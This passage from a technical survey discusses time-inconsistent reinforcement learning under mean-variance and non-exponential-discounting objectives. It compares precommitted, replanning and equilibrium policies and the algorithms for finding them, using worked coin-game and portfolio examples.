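The problem stays NP-hard even when every reward is small if the agent cannot remember the reward it has collected, as with a policy network whose only input is the current state. The proof uses a task in which some runs end immediately with a return of 0 and the others start at a randomly chosen logical clause such as "A or not B or C". The agent picks one of the three terms, receives 1 if the term is plain and −1 if it is negated, and moves to a state for that variable, where it chooses a second reward of 1 or −1. An agent with memory can always cancel the first reward, but one without memory must make the same choice at a variable's state whichever clause it came from. Choices that always cancel the first reward therefore correspond to an assignment of true and false that satisfies every clause, and finding such an assignment is the NP-hard problem 3SAT.

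Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, illustrate the trade-off between mean and variance with an eight-state problem. The agent makes two choices in a row, each worth 1 or −1, and the only randomness comes from its policy. Deterministic policies return −2, 0 or 2 with no variance. Any other mean requires randomising, and a policy with mean 1 has a variance of at least 1. The set of achievable mean-variance pairs is therefore not convex, since zero variance is possible at means of 0 and 2 but not at a mean of 1.

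A learner can get stuck at a bad policy here. Suppose it gains 1 and then loses 1, for a sure return of 0. If it instead gains 1 at the second step with a small probability ε, the mean rises by 2ε and the variance by about 4ε, so the score falls whenever c is above 1/2. But always gaining 1 at the second step gives a sure return of 2, which scores better for every c.

### Guessing the mean in advance

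The standard way to deal with the squared mean is to guess the mean and correct the guess later. For any number y,

E[(R − y)²] = Var[R] + (E[R] − y)².

The left side is smallest when y equals the mean, and there it equals the variance. Maximising E[R] − c Var[R] over policies is therefore the same as maximising

E[R − c(R − y)²]

over both policies and y. For a fixed y this is the expectation of a function of the return, so state augmentation works. The agent tracks y minus the reward so far, which is the stock of Ávila Pires and colleagues with its sign reversed. Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, who call y the pseudo mean, give the recursion as

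Vₜ(s, y) = max { r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′, y − r(s, a)) },

where the maximum runs over actions a and the value after the last step is −cy². This does not contradict the hardness results, because the number of possible running totals can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

In the coin example with y = 2, a return of 4 has a value of 3, and returns of 0 and 8 each have a value of −1. The average value is therefore 1 for entering and taking 4, −1 for entering and taking 8, and about −0.06 for leaving. The best plan is to enter and take 4. Its mean return matches the guess of 2, so its value of 1 is also its true mean-variance score.

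To find y, Xia and Yu alternate between setting y to the mean of the current policy and solving for the best policy given that y. They prove that the score never falls and that, with finitely many states and actions, the procedure stops after finitely many rounds. But it may stop at a local optimum. At y = 0.5, leaving is worth 0.5, while entering and taking 4 is worth only 0.4375. Since leaving has a mean of 0.5, y does not change. Every starting guess below 7/12 leads to this policy, which achieves half the best possible score.

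A starting guess above 4 shows why the algorithm also has to check for ties. At y = 5, the best policy is to enter and take 8. Its mean is 4, so y becomes 4, where taking 4 and taking 8 are tied. Xia and Yu's algorithm then checks whether a tied policy has a higher true score. Taking 4 scores 1 and taking 8 scores 0, so it switches to taking 4, y becomes 2, and the search ends at the best plan.

Gradient ascent has the same weakness. Suppose a learner already takes 4 on heads and adjusts only its probability p of entering. Its score is

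0.5 − 0.0625p + 0.5625p²,

which falls until p = 1/18 and rises after that. A learner that starts below 1/18 therefore ends up leaving. At p = 1/18 the mean return is 7/12, the same threshold as for y. The two thresholds agree because the slope of the mean-variance objective equals the slope of E[R − c(R − y)²] with y held at the current mean.

Holding y fixed thus gives the mean-variance version of the temporary reward from the previous section. Moving all the way to the newest policy could overshoot there, but here it cannot lower the score, because the score is convex in the return distribution and a convex function lies above its tangents. The designer can therefore keep the last policy, although it may be stuck at a poor corner.

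### From policy gradients to global guarantees

Measuring the variance of a given policy is much easier than finding the best policy. Matthew Sobel showed in 1982 that the variance of a fixed policy's discounted return satisfies linear equations similar to Bellman's. Tamar and colleagues derived the counterpart for undiscounted runs that end, along with a gradient that a learner can estimate from simulated runs:

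∇Var[R] = E[R² ∇log P] − 2 E[R] ∇E[R],

where P is the probability of the run under the current policy. The last term multiplies two expectations, so the learner needs a separate estimate of the mean return. Tamar and colleagues use this gradient to maximise expected return under a cap on variance, with a penalty on the squared excess. They also use it to maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean divided by the standard deviation. They prove that their methods converge to local optima.

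Xie, Liu and colleagues introduced a variable like y into reinforcement learning in 2018, using an equivalent formula for the squared mean. When that variable is held fixed, the product of expectations disappears, so one run is enough for an unbiased gradient estimate. According to Xia and Yu, the gradient methods that followed in 2020 and 2021 still found only local optima.

*Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Xia and Ma, 2023) finds a global optimum for a different quantity, the long-run variance of the reward per step. An agent whose reward alternates between 0 and 2 has a per-step variance of 1, although its total over any even number of steps is certain. The per-step problem is easier because (r − y)² depends only on the current step's reward and y, so the agent needs no running total. The algorithm repeatedly picks a y, solves the ordinary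 problem, and discards policies that cannot be the best.

The formula for E[(R − y)²] shows why solving for one value of y can rule out many policies. Suppose the best policy for some y has mean m. A policy whose mean is closer to y has a smaller penalty for the gap between its mean and y. Since it still does no better at that y, its true score cannot be higher than the best policy's. In the coin example, the best policy at y = 1 is to enter and take 4, with a mean of 2, so no policy with a mean between 0 and 2 can have a higher true score. The same policy is best at y = 3, which covers means from 2 to 4. Every policy's mean is between 0 and 4, so these two calculations prove that the plan is the best one.

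This argument also works for the variance of total return, but each calculation then needs the running total in the state, which may require too much computation. Xia and Yu show that their alternating updates always find the best plan if the states and actions range over convex sets and the next state and the reward are linear in both. The best value is then concave in y, so it has only one peak. The coin example doesn't meet these conditions because its choices are discrete.

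They tested the algorithm on three problems. In a portfolio problem with four periods, three risky assets and no limit on borrowing, five starting guesses between 2 and 20 all led to the same plan, which matched a formula that Duan Li and Wan-Lung Ng derived in 2000. The algorithm also found the best plan every time in a queue-control problem. In an inventory problem with whole-number orders, some starting guesses led to local optima when the initial stock was 5 or more, but their scores were close to the best, and the shortfall was much smaller than in the coin example.

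Nicole Bäuerle and Anna Jaśkiewicz took another approach in 2025. As Xia and Yu describe it, they treat the whole probability distribution over states as the state of a new problem. The Bellman equation then holds, because choosing an action after heads still involves weighing the probability of tails. But the new state space is continuous and high-dimensional, and the problem is computationally intractable.

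### Learning to invest

Portfolio choice usually satisfies the linearity condition, and researchers have learned precommitted plans for it without first estimating a model of the market. Wang and Zhou (2019), in *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, consider an investor who trades continuously between a riskless asset and one risky asset and wants the lowest variance of final wealth for a given mean z. They replace the variance with the expected squared distance of final wealth from a number w, and then adjust w until the mean equals z. This is the same method as before, because R − c(R − y)² equals −c(R − w)² plus a constant when w = y + 1/(2c).

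For a fixed w the best amount to hold in the risky asset is

(ρ/σ)(w − x),

where x is current wealth, σ is the asset's volatility, and ρ is its average return above the riskless rate divided by σ. For example, suppose the asset beats the riskless rate by 10 percentage points a year on average and has a volatility of 20%. An investor with wealth of 1 wants an average of 1.1 after a year, both measured net of riskless interest. Then w is about 1.45, and the investor starts by borrowing a little to hold 1.13 in the risky asset. If wealth falls to 0.9 the holding rises to 1.38, and if wealth rises to 1.2 it falls to 0.63. A precommitted investor keeps w fixed throughout, while a naive one keeps recomputing it.

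Wang and Zhou's algorithm learns this rule from data, drawing the holding from a normal distribution whose spread shrinks towards the end of the period. It lowers w when average final wealth is above the target and raises w when it is below. Wang and Zhou prove that, for a fixed w, an exact policy update never worsens the objective. In nearly all their simulations, the method beat both an approach that estimates the market's parameters and one based on deep neural networks.

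*Mean–Variance Portfolio Selection by Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Jia and Zhou, 2024) extends the approach to many stocks and bounds its regret, the total shortfall in Sharpe ratio over N training rounds compared with an investor who knows the market. Regret grows at most as √N times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of N, so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. The proof assumes constant average returns and volatilities, no trading costs, and an investor too small to move prices. Such an investor can calculate from observed prices what any other portfolio would have earned. Random trades help compute gradients in training, but with real money they only add variance, so the method invests without them.

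For their market tests, Huang and colleagues used a modified algorithm that the regret bound does not cover. They drew ten stocks at random from 300 members of the S&P 500, rebalanced monthly from 2000 to 2020, and repeated this 100 times. The target return was 15% a year. The table gives average results for the learned strategy and some of the 14 strategies it was compared with.

| Strategy | Annual return, 2000–2020 | Sharpe ratio, 2000–2020 | Sharpe ratio, 2000–2010 | Sharpe ratio, 2010–2020 |
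|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned strategy | 12.52% | 0.567 | 0.381 | 0.946 |
| Robust mean-variance | 9.89% | 0.532 | 0.284 | 0.951 |
| Equal weights | 10.28% | 0.496 | 0.319 | 0.780 |
| Minimum variance | 8.86% | 0.488 | 0.197 | 0.974 |
| S&P 500 index | 5.90% | 0.311 | −0.041 | 0.887 |
| Continuous-time plan with estimated parameters | −2.22% | 0.120 | −0.060 | 0.582 |

The poor result in the last row supports learning the plan directly. The strategy in that row solves the same kind of problem but estimates the market's parameters first, and estimation errors bankrupted it in some runs. The learned strategy's advantage came mainly from the first decade. In the second, its Sharpe ratio did not differ significantly from those of the other leading strategies. The learned strategy also fell 58% from peak to trough on average, compared with 55% for the index, though it recovered in 409 days rather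 than 869. The stock pool included only companies listed continuously from 1990 to 2020, which favours every strategy using those stocks over the index.

These tests are weaker evidence about precommitment itself. To make the comparison fair, Huang and colleagues required every strategy to keep all its wealth in stocks, so they rescaled the learned holdings to add up to current wealth. The learned rule makes every holding proportional to w − x. Rescaling cancels this factor, so the strategy no longer moves out of stocks as wealth approaches w. The results therefore support the learned mix of stocks. The regret bound also measures this mix, since the Sharpe ratio in their model does not depend on w.

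### Giving up reward on purpose

An agent following a mean-variance plan can turn down reward because, for a fixed y, the value R − c(R − y)² rises until the return R reaches w = y + 1/(2c) and then falls. In the coin example, c = 1/4 and the best plan has y = 2, so w is 4, and the agent takes 4 when it could have 8.

In longer tasks the agent may go further and throw away reward it already has. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that a decision maker with unexpectedly large early rewards "may actively seek to incur losses" later to keep the variance small. The same happens under the investment rule if wealth rises above w. The holding (ρ/σ)(w − x) is then negative, so the investor bets against an asset that is expected to beat the riskless rate and loses money on average. This cannot happen under the exact rule in Wang and Zhou's model, where prices never jump and the investor sells continuously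 as wealth approaches w, but an investor who trades once a month could overshoot w.

Whether this behaviour is a fault depends on why the designer penalised variance. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of a manufacturing process that should deposit a lot of material but also make the components similar. Too much material on one component is then a defect, so it makes sense to hold back after a good start. An investor rarely has a comparable reason to avoid a surplus. To rule out this behaviour, a designer can check that w is at least as high as the highest possible return, because more reward then always improves the value that the plan maximises. With c = 0.1 in the coin example, the best plan has a mean of 4 and w is 9, so the agent takes the 8.

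## The case for planning afresh at every step

The case for planning afresh is that an agent cannot change past outcomes, so only what can still follow from the current state should matter. In the coin example, an agent that settles for 4 on heads gives up reward for the sake of runs that can no longer happen.

A precommitted plan can also treat people in identical positions differently. Suppose a riskless asset pays 2% a year, and a risky one returns 8% on average with a volatility of 20%. An investor starts with wealth of 1, aims to maximize the mean minus the variance of wealth after ten years, and has 2 after five years. Under the precommitted formula in *On time consistency for mean-variance portfolio selection* (Vigna, 2020), this investor should now hold 0.33 in the risky asset. Under the same formula, someone who starts at that moment with 2, the same objective and five years to go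 should hold 1.06, although the two investors differ only in their pasts.

### Dynamic optimality

Jesper Pedersen and Goran Peskir formalized this view for mean-variance investors in 2017 as dynamic optimality. As Van Staden, Dang and Forsyth state it in *On the Distribution of Terminal Wealth under Dynamic Mean-Variance Optimal Investment Strategies* (2021), a policy is dynamically optimal if, at every time and level of wealth, some plan that begins with the policy's action scores at least as high from there as any plan that begins differently. The agent need not follow that plan beyond its first step. In the coin example, entering the game passes this test because the agent plans to take 4, although it will later abandon that plan.

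To find the policy, one takes the precommitted rule and replaces the starting time and wealth with the current ones. The holding is still proportional to w − x, where x is current wealth, but the replanning investor resets w at every moment, and the new gap between w and x depends only on the time left. With c as the weight on variance, r as the riskless rate and ρ again as the risky asset's average return above that rate divided by its volatility σ, the amount held at time t is

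(ρ / 2cσ) · e^((ρ² − r)(T − t)).

The equilibrium investor's formula is the same without the ρ² in the exponent, so this investor always holds less before the end.

The table shows the results of Vigna's formulas for the ten-year example. The last column gives the value of the same objective when it is applied again after five years, based on each investor's wealth at that point and the strategy each will keep following, and averaged over the possible levels of wealth.

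| Investor | Mean final wealth | Standard deviation | Score judged from the start | Average score after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | 1.95 | 0.60 | 1.59 | 1.73 |
| Equilibrium | 1.67 | 0.47 | 1.45 | 1.56 |
| Replanning | 1.95 | 0.79 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| Riskless asset only | 1.22 | 0 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

The precommitted and replanning investors have the same mean outcome because, averaged over all runs, they hold the same amount at every date. But the precommitted investor's final outcomes vary less, because that investor holds less after gains and more after losses, while the replanning investor does neither.

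Vigna proves that the replanning investor always comes last of the three when judged from the start. The formulas also imply that replanning scores worse than never investing in the risky asset when ρ²T is above log 3, about 1.1. In this market, that means horizons longer than about 12 years.

Vigna objects that comparing the investors only at the start favours precommitment by construction, and so compares their average scores at later dates too. On this measure, the replanning investor overtakes the equilibrium investor after 1.28 years. Vigna also states that the precommitted investor stays ahead of the replanning one until the end, but the derivation contains an error. Calculating the precommitted investor's average remaining variance requires averaging the squared gap between w and wealth, but Vigna squares the average gap. Halfway through the example, this gives 0.14 instead of 0.22.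 With the correction, the replanning investor overtakes the precommitted one after about 3.6 years and stays ahead until the end, when the two tie.

The corrected result supports the case for replanning, but the measure is questionable because each later score leaves out the variance the investor has already been through. On the last day no variance remains, so the average score is just the mean, and an investor who had held twice as much throughout would score higher than everyone in the table.

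Van Staden and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting each investor's weight on variance until all have the same mean. The precommitted investor then has the lowest variance, followed by the equilibrium investor and then the replanning one. In the example, with a mean of 1.95, their standard deviations are 0.60, 0.77 and 0.79. Van Staden and colleagues also find that precommitment gives final wealth a long lower tail, meaning a small chance of very large losses. This fits with buying more of the risky asset as its price falls.

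### Systems that replan by design

Some controllers replan at every step even if their designers never considered time inconsistency. Vigna compares dynamic optimality to receding-horizon control, also called model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, measures the new state and plans again. Using the new measurement corrects for disturbances and model errors. With an accurate model, replanning does no harm if the objective is the expected return up to a fixed end time, but with a mean-variance objective it produces a naive agent.

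Vigna notes that the investor's horizon shrinks as the end approaches, while a receding-horizon controller usually plans the same distance ahead each time. In the example, an investor who always planned ten years ahead would keep 1.51 in the risky asset even as the real deadline approached.

An agent that searches a learned model of its environment before each action has the same structure. Whether it is naive depends on what the search maximises. If it scores plans by the mean and variance of future reward from the current state, it restarts the objective at every step. A fleet controller does the same if it applies its average energy cap afresh whenever it plans. If the agent maximises the expectation of −c(R − w)², with past reward included in R and w kept at its original value, each new plan agrees with the old one, and the agent can still use new measurements. The trouble therefore comes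 from restarting the objective, which replanning does not require.

Retraining during deployment is a slower form of replanning. Each time an operator retrains a policy on the original objective from the current state, the new policy replaces the old plan. A few restarts are enough to lose most of the advantage of precommitment. If the investor in the example restarts the precommitted rule once, after five years, the standard deviation of final wealth rises from 0.60 to 0.70. Restarting every year raises it to 0.78, close to the 0.79 of continuous replanning. The mean is 1.95 in every case.

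Continuous replanning also does less damage over a shorter horizon. Over one year instead of ten, it raises the standard deviation only from 0.153 to 0.157. A controller with a short task may gain more from fresh measurements than it loses by restarting its objective.

### What the investor ends up doing

In discrete time, the naive policy can be built by joining the first steps of successive plans. This fails in continuous time because the investor abandons each plan the instant it is made, and a holding kept for a single instant has no effect on wealth. Chen and Zhou (2022), in *Naïve Markowitz Policies*, solve this by approximation. They divide the period into 2ⁿ equal intervals and let the investor replan only at the start of each one. As n grows, the policies themselves may not converge, so Chen and Zhou take the limit of the wealth paths and look for the policy that generates it.

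They prove that, at each moment, the limiting investor holds the portfolio that a precommitted plan made at that moment would start with. The dynamically optimal policy follows the same rule, but here the rule is derived from an explicit model of replanning and for any number of stocks.

Chen and Zhou study objectives that scale with wealth. In one of them, the investor always wants average growth of k a year from the current level of wealth, with as little variance as possible. With one stock and constant parameters, the share of wealth in the risky asset is then

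(ρ/σ) · (e^((k − r)(T − t)) − 1) / (1 − e^(−ρ²(T − t))).

In the market above, an investor who wants 5% a year holds 88% of wealth in the risky asset at the start, 67% halfway through, and close to 50% at the end.

If wealth reaches 1.5 after five years, the original plan would cut the holding to 0.39, since most of the target is already within reach. The naive investor instead wants 5% a year on the larger sum and holds 1.00. If wealth is still 1 after five years, the original plan would raise the holding to 1.14, while the naive investor holds 0.67. The original plan can open with a large position because its later steps limit the spread of outcomes, but the naive investor takes one opening position after another and never reaches those steps.

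In Chen and Zhou's other main case, the weight on variance is inversely proportional to wealth. The table compares both cases with the fixed weight that Pedersen and Peskir used, over ten years, starting with a wealth of 1. Both weights equal 1 at the start, so the original plan is the same.

| Objective | Planned mean and standard deviation | Actual mean and standard deviation | Lowest possible standard deviation for the actual mean |
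|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight on variance | 1.95, 0.60 | 1.95, 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Weight inversely proportional to wealth | 1.95, 0.60 | 2.34, 1.87 | 0.93 |
| Growth of 5% a year | 1.65, 0.35 | 1.83, 0.84 | 0.51 |

The naive investor ends with a higher mean than planned only in the last two rows, where the objective becomes more ambitious or allows more risk as wealth rises. The extra variance appears in all three rows.

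Chen and Zhou show that the naive policy is inefficient from any starting time and wealth, meaning that another policy has the same mean and a lower variance. This is because only one policy achieves a given mean with the lowest variance, and that policy is a precommitted plan, which the naive investor does not follow.

They also compare the naive investor with two kinds of equilibrium investor, one that weighs the mean against the variance and one that minimises variance while meeting a target for the mean. For one stock with constant parameters, and for both objectives that scale with wealth, they prove that the naive investor holds a larger share of wealth in the risky asset than the equilibrium investor until the final moment. With the 5% growth target, the second equilibrium investor keeps exactly half of wealth in the risky asset throughout, which meets the target with a standard deviation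 of 0.53.

The equilibrium investors hold less risk, but they are not necessarily a good model to follow. Van Staden, Dang and Forsyth warn in *Practical investment consequences of the scalarization parameter formulation* (2021) that equilibrium planning can give undesirable results when the weight on variance is inversely proportional to wealth, a weighting popular in research on pensions and insurance.

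### Whether such a policy is optimal

Chen and Zhou reject the term "dynamic optimality". They argue that no policy can be dynamically optimal in a time-inconsistent problem, because the investor abandons each optimal plan as soon as he or she makes it. They consider the resulting policy inefficient and "not optimal in any sense". They also complain that Pedersen and Peskir conjectured their formula for a market with one stock without explaining where it came from.

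Vigna had already proposed a standard, "preferences consistency", that favours the replanning investor, who applies the original objective, with the original weight on variance, at every date. Vigna says the precommitted and equilibrium investors lack this consistency because they act on preferences other than the mean-variance ones they started with. After the start, the precommitted investor behaves like someone who wants final wealth to be close to a fixed target. The equilibrium investor behaves throughout like someone maximising an exponential utility.

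Vigna judges each decision separately, while Chen and Zhou judge the whole sequence of actions. The replanning investor meets Vigna's standard because every action is the first step of the best plan available at that moment. But no mean-variance investor would choose the resulting sequence at any point.

The weakness of the first standard is that it credits an action with the value of later steps the agent will not take. This is reasonable if the agent cannot know that it will replan. But an agent that does know should, even by its present judgement alone, value the first step by what will actually follow, which in the coin example means leaving.

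## The case for an equilibrium among the agent's successive selves

If an agent cannot bind its later selves, some plans that score well on its objective are unavailable to it. In the coin example, it cannot get the best plan's score of 1, because its later self will take 8 on heads. Supporters of equilibrium planning therefore consider only plans that every later self will carry out.

Lesmana and Pun give the example of a system that acts on a person's behalf and keeps learning. Its designer wants it to reconsider its plan when new information arrives, but doing so may lead it to abandon a precommitted plan. It will keep to an equilibrium policy if the objective and the model of the environment stay the same, because every self already prefers its own part in the policy. Lesmana and Pun point out that an equilibrium policy does not protect the agent against surprises from outside.

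An equilibrium policy also treats people in identical positions alike, because it does not depend on the past. The two investors in the earlier example, who each have wealth of 2 and five years to go but different pasts, would both hold 0.68 in the risky asset.

### A game with one player per decision

Lesmana and Pun turn the problem into a game with one player for each time step. The player at step t sees the current state x, picks the action there and knows what every later player will do in every state. Its payoff is the agent's objective, applied to what follows from x. Let Qₜ(x, a) be the score from x if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy π afterwards. Then π is an equilibrium policy if

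Qₜ(x, πₜ(x)) ≥ Qₜ(x, a)

for every step t, state x and action a.

The condition applies even in states that the policy never reaches. In the coin example, the equilibrium policy is to leave at the start and to take 8 on heads, although an agent that leaves never sees the coin land. The action on heads still matters because it determines the value of entering.

### Restoring the recursion

One can find the equilibrium by working backward from the last step, as in dynamic programming, but the score of each state is no longer enough. For a mean-variance objective, the calculation also needs g(s), the expected return from state s onward. By the law of total variance, the variance of the return from s is the average variance that will remain at the next state, plus the variance of g across the possible next states. If V(s) is the mean-variance score from s and c is the weight on variance, then

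V(s) = max { E[V(s′)] − c · Var(g(s′)) },

where the maximum runs over actions. After choosing the action, one sets g(s) to the average of g(s′) under that action and moves back a step. This version assumes that the whole return arrives at the end of the run, where V and g both equal it. If rewards arrive along the way, one starts from zero at the end and adds each step's reward to both V(s′) and g(s′).

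In the coin example the agent takes 8 on heads, so V and g are both 8 there. Both are 0 on tails. The average of V is 4 and the variance of g is 16, so entering is worth 4 − 16/4 = 0. Leaving is worth 0.5, so the agent leaves.

This recursion doesn't need the running total or the guessed mean that the precommitted plan needs. It takes a single pass through the states, whereas finding the precommitted plan is NP-hard. It is faster because it solves a different problem, and its solution can be far worse when judged from the start. In Mannor and Tsitsiklis's puzzle, suppose the numbers are 5, 3 and 2. Once the coin lands tails, no randomness remains, so each self adds its number and the return is 10. With c = 3, this policy scores 5 − 3 × 25 = −70 from the start, while the precommitted plan, which adds 5 and subtracts 3 and 2, scores 0.

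Björk and Murgoci derived the recursion for their general objective, E[F(X)] + G(E[X]). It is

V(s) = max { E[V(s′)] − E[G(g(s′))] + G(E[g(s′)]) }.

Each V(s′) includes G evaluated at the next self's expectation. The recursion replaces that term with G evaluated at the present self's expectation. If G is linear, the two terms cancel and leave the Bellman equation. If G(x) = cx², they differ by c times the variance of g, as above.

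The correction can also raise the score. In the earlier fairness example, the precommitted plan leaves one person with nothing however the coin lands, so it scores 0 in both branches. Evaluated from the start, the plan scores 2, all of which comes from the correction. But the self that sees heads would split the money, so in equilibrium the score from the start is only 1.

If F also depends on the agent's current state, the calculation needs a third function, which gives the expected value of F as judged from one state while the agent is in another. An exact table of this function has an entry for each pair of states, so memory can become a problem with far fewer states than it does for mean-variance.

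### Backward policy iteration

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually improve an existing policy instead of solving the whole problem at once. Switching to better actions in some states never lowers the value of any other state under a standard objective, but it can under a mean-variance objective, as when the agent in the coin example switches from 4 to 8 on heads.

Lesmana and Pun's algorithm, backward policy iteration, allows for this. Each round sweeps from the last step to the first. At each step, the algorithm scores the actions using the later actions already chosen in that sweep, and it changes the current action only if another is strictly better. It stops when a whole sweep changes nothing. Starting from "enter and take 4", the first sweep switches to 8 on heads and then, given that choice, switches to leaving at the start. The second sweep changes nothing, so the algorithm stops.

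Lesmana and Pun prove that the algorithm stops by ranking policies in a lexicographic order. Of two policies, the one with the higher score at the latest step where their scores differ ranks higher. In the example, the new policy scores 8 on heads and 0.5 at the start, while the old one scored 4 and 1. The new policy ranks higher because heads comes later, even though the first self is worse off. Every round that changes the policy moves it up this order, so no policy can recur. With finitely many states and actions, the algorithm must therefore stop, and it can stop only at an equilibrium.

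If the algorithm picks the best action at each step, rather than just a better one, the first sweep finds an equilibrium and the second confirms it. When actions are continuous, an exact search may be impractical. A search limited to nearby actions guarantees only a local equilibrium, in which no self gains from a small change to its action.

The rule about ties is also necessary. Suppose that on heads the agent chooses between a sure 4 and an even gamble on 3 or 7. The gamble has a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, so with c = 1/4 both options score 4. But at the start, entering scores 1 if the later self will take the sure 4 and about 0.44 if it will gamble. An algorithm that kept switching between the tied options would therefore also keep switching between entering and leaving, and might never stop. Ties don't cause this problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, because either tied action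 gives earlier steps the same value.

Lesmana and Pun also give versions that learn from simulated runs. For mean-variance, the learner keeps estimates of both the score and the expected return of each action. After a step from s to s′, it moves the score of the chosen action towards

V(s′) − c(g(s′)² − g²),

where g without an argument is the expected return of the chosen action. In the coin example g is 4 for entering. The target is 8 − (64 − 16)/4 = −4 after heads and 0 + 16/4 = 4 after tails, which average to the correct score of 0. The learner therefore doesn't need to observe both branches in the same run. The convergence proofs assume full sweeps with exact scores, however, and do not cover these learning versions.

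Lesmana and Pun tested a gradient-based version on an investor who trades 100 times in a year, with c = 0.6. The simulated stock had a volatility of 30% and an average annual return of either 20% or −20%, and the riskless rate was 2%. In the rising market, the learned policy gained about 35% on average with a standard deviation of 50%, compared with 32% and 50% for the exact equilibrium. In the falling market, where the investor bets against the stock, it gained about 45% with a standard deviation of about 60%, compared with 47% and 61% for the exact equilibrium. The test was easy because the algorithm started with the correct form for both the policy and the scores, and with score estimates close to the true ones. It had to learn only the mean and variance of the stock's return.

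### Convergence without a last step

In continuous time there is no last decision from which to work backward, and the definition of equilibrium is different. If a self deviates for a short interval, its gain divided by the length of the interval must not be positive in the limit as the interval shrinks to zero. This condition is slightly weaker than the one for discrete steps because it allows gains that shrink faster than the interval.

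Dai, Dong and Jia (2021), in *Learning Equilibrium Mean-Variance Strategy*, studied an investor who does not know how the stock's average return and volatility depend on market conditions. They use a mean-variance objective for the logarithm of wealth, with an entropy bonus for randomising. In equilibrium, the investor draws the share of wealth to hold in the stock from a normal distribution. The mean of this distribution is the share an investor without the bonus would hold, so exploring does not change the average share. For a model in which the stock's average return varies over time, they prove that their algorithm converges from a carefully chosen first guess. Huang and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on policy iteration, object that this guess must already be close to the equilibrium, which a designer may not know.

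Huang and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges from any sufficiently smooth starting guess when the objective includes a nonlinear function G of an expected outcome. In each round, the algorithm computes the current policy's score and expected outcome, then forms a new policy that draws each action with probability proportional to exp(q/λ). λ is the weight on entropy, and q is the action's immediate reward plus the value of the direction in which it pushes the state. That value depends on the slope of G at the outcome expected from the current state, so each self recalculates the temporary reward from its own position. A precommitted agent would instead keep the weights set at the start.

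Because scores can fall from one round to the next, the usual proof of convergence does not work. Huang and colleagues instead show that the difference between successive rounds shrinks exponentially, which means the policies must approach a limit, and that limit is an equilibrium. The equations that describe this equilibrium have only one smooth solution, so different starting guesses lead to the same policy.

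The theorem does not cover the standard mean-variance investor. It allows actions to change the average movement of the state but not the size of its random fluctuations, and buying more of a risky asset changes both. It also requires bounded rewards, while wealth has no upper limit. Huang and colleagues' numerical examples concern a worker's effort under an incentive contract and withdrawals from a retirement account, and in both the inconsistency comes from non-exponential discounting.

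The theorem is also limited to finding the equilibrium of a problem with an entropy bonus. Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, warn that reducing the bonus may not bring the policy close to the original equilibrium when actions affect the fluctuations. They therefore train a deterministic policy without the bonus, alternating between two stages. The first holds functions such as g fixed, which leaves an ordinary problem with a modified reward, and improves the policy by small gradient steps. The second holds the policy fixed and re-estimates those functions from observed runs.

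Suppose we apply a discrete version of this method to the coin example, starting with an estimate of g = 4 on heads. The penalty for entering is then 4/4 = 1, so the agent plans to take 8 on heads and enters, with an apparent score of 4 − 1 = 3. Re-estimating g on heads gives 8, which raises the penalty to 4, so the agent leaves.

On a mean-variance portfolio problem, the learned policy and its score closely matched the known equilibrium after 10,000 training episodes. The method also learned faster and more accurately than an alternative with an entropy bonus. But Guo and colleagues built the exact form of the solution into the functions they trained, so this test, like Lesmana and Pun's, shows only that the method can find the right parameters. Their convergence proof covers the re-estimation stage, not the whole alternation. In a second problem, where the inconsistency came from discounting,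 the learned policies varied noticeably more between training runs than under exponential discounting.

### When no deterministic equilibrium exists

In a task with finitely many steps and actions, working backward always produces a policy from which no self gains by switching to another single action. But a self may gain by randomising. Suppose an agent can give 4 to either of two people and wants to maximise the smaller of their expected returns. Choosing one person outright makes the smaller expected return 0, but choosing by a fair coin toss raises it to 2. If selves may randomise, only the coin toss is an equilibrium.

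In a task without a final step, non-exponential discounting can cause the same problem. Suppose that at each step an agent can either wait and receive a reward of 1, or take a reward of 3 and end the task. The agent gives full weight to rewards at this step and the next, and none to later ones. If later selves always take the 3, waiting is worth 1 + 3 = 4, so the present self waits. If later selves always wait, waiting is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so the present self takes the 3. Neither deterministic stationary policy is therefore an equilibrium. But if every self takes the 3 with probability one half, the expected reward at the next step is 2. Waiting is then worth 1 + 2 = 3, the same as taking, and no self gains by changing.

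*Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* (Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues, 2023) proves that a randomised stationary equilibrium exists for very general forms of discounting, with finitely many states and a continuous range of actions. The proof adds an entropy bonus so that a fixed-point theorem applies, then shrinks the bonus to zero. The paper notes that randomising is unnecessary with exponential discounting.

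An agent can use memory instead of randomness. In the waiting example, it can count the steps, take the 3 at odd steps and wait at even ones. A self at an odd step prefers 3 to 2, and a self at an even step prefers waiting for 4 to taking 3, so both keep to the policy. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that a deterministic equilibrium always exists if actions may depend on the whole history, there are finitely many actions and observations, and distant rewards matter less and less.

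Both theorems concern discounting, so they do not settle the question for a mean-variance objective with no final step. Randomising is less likely to help with that objective, because mixing two actions with different means adds variance. A self that is indifferent between two such actions will strictly prefer either one to a mixture.

### When there are several

In the waiting example, taking the 3 at even steps and waiting at odd ones is also an equilibrium, and it gives the first self 4 instead of 3. Lattimore and Hutter describe a similar case, in which an agent that looks only two steps ahead can collect a reward only once. The reward is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. A naive agent always plans to collect at the next step, so it never collects. One equilibrium is to collect at odd steps, which yields 1/2, and another is to collect at even steps,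 which yields 2/3. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self, which moves first, would choose the second equilibrium.

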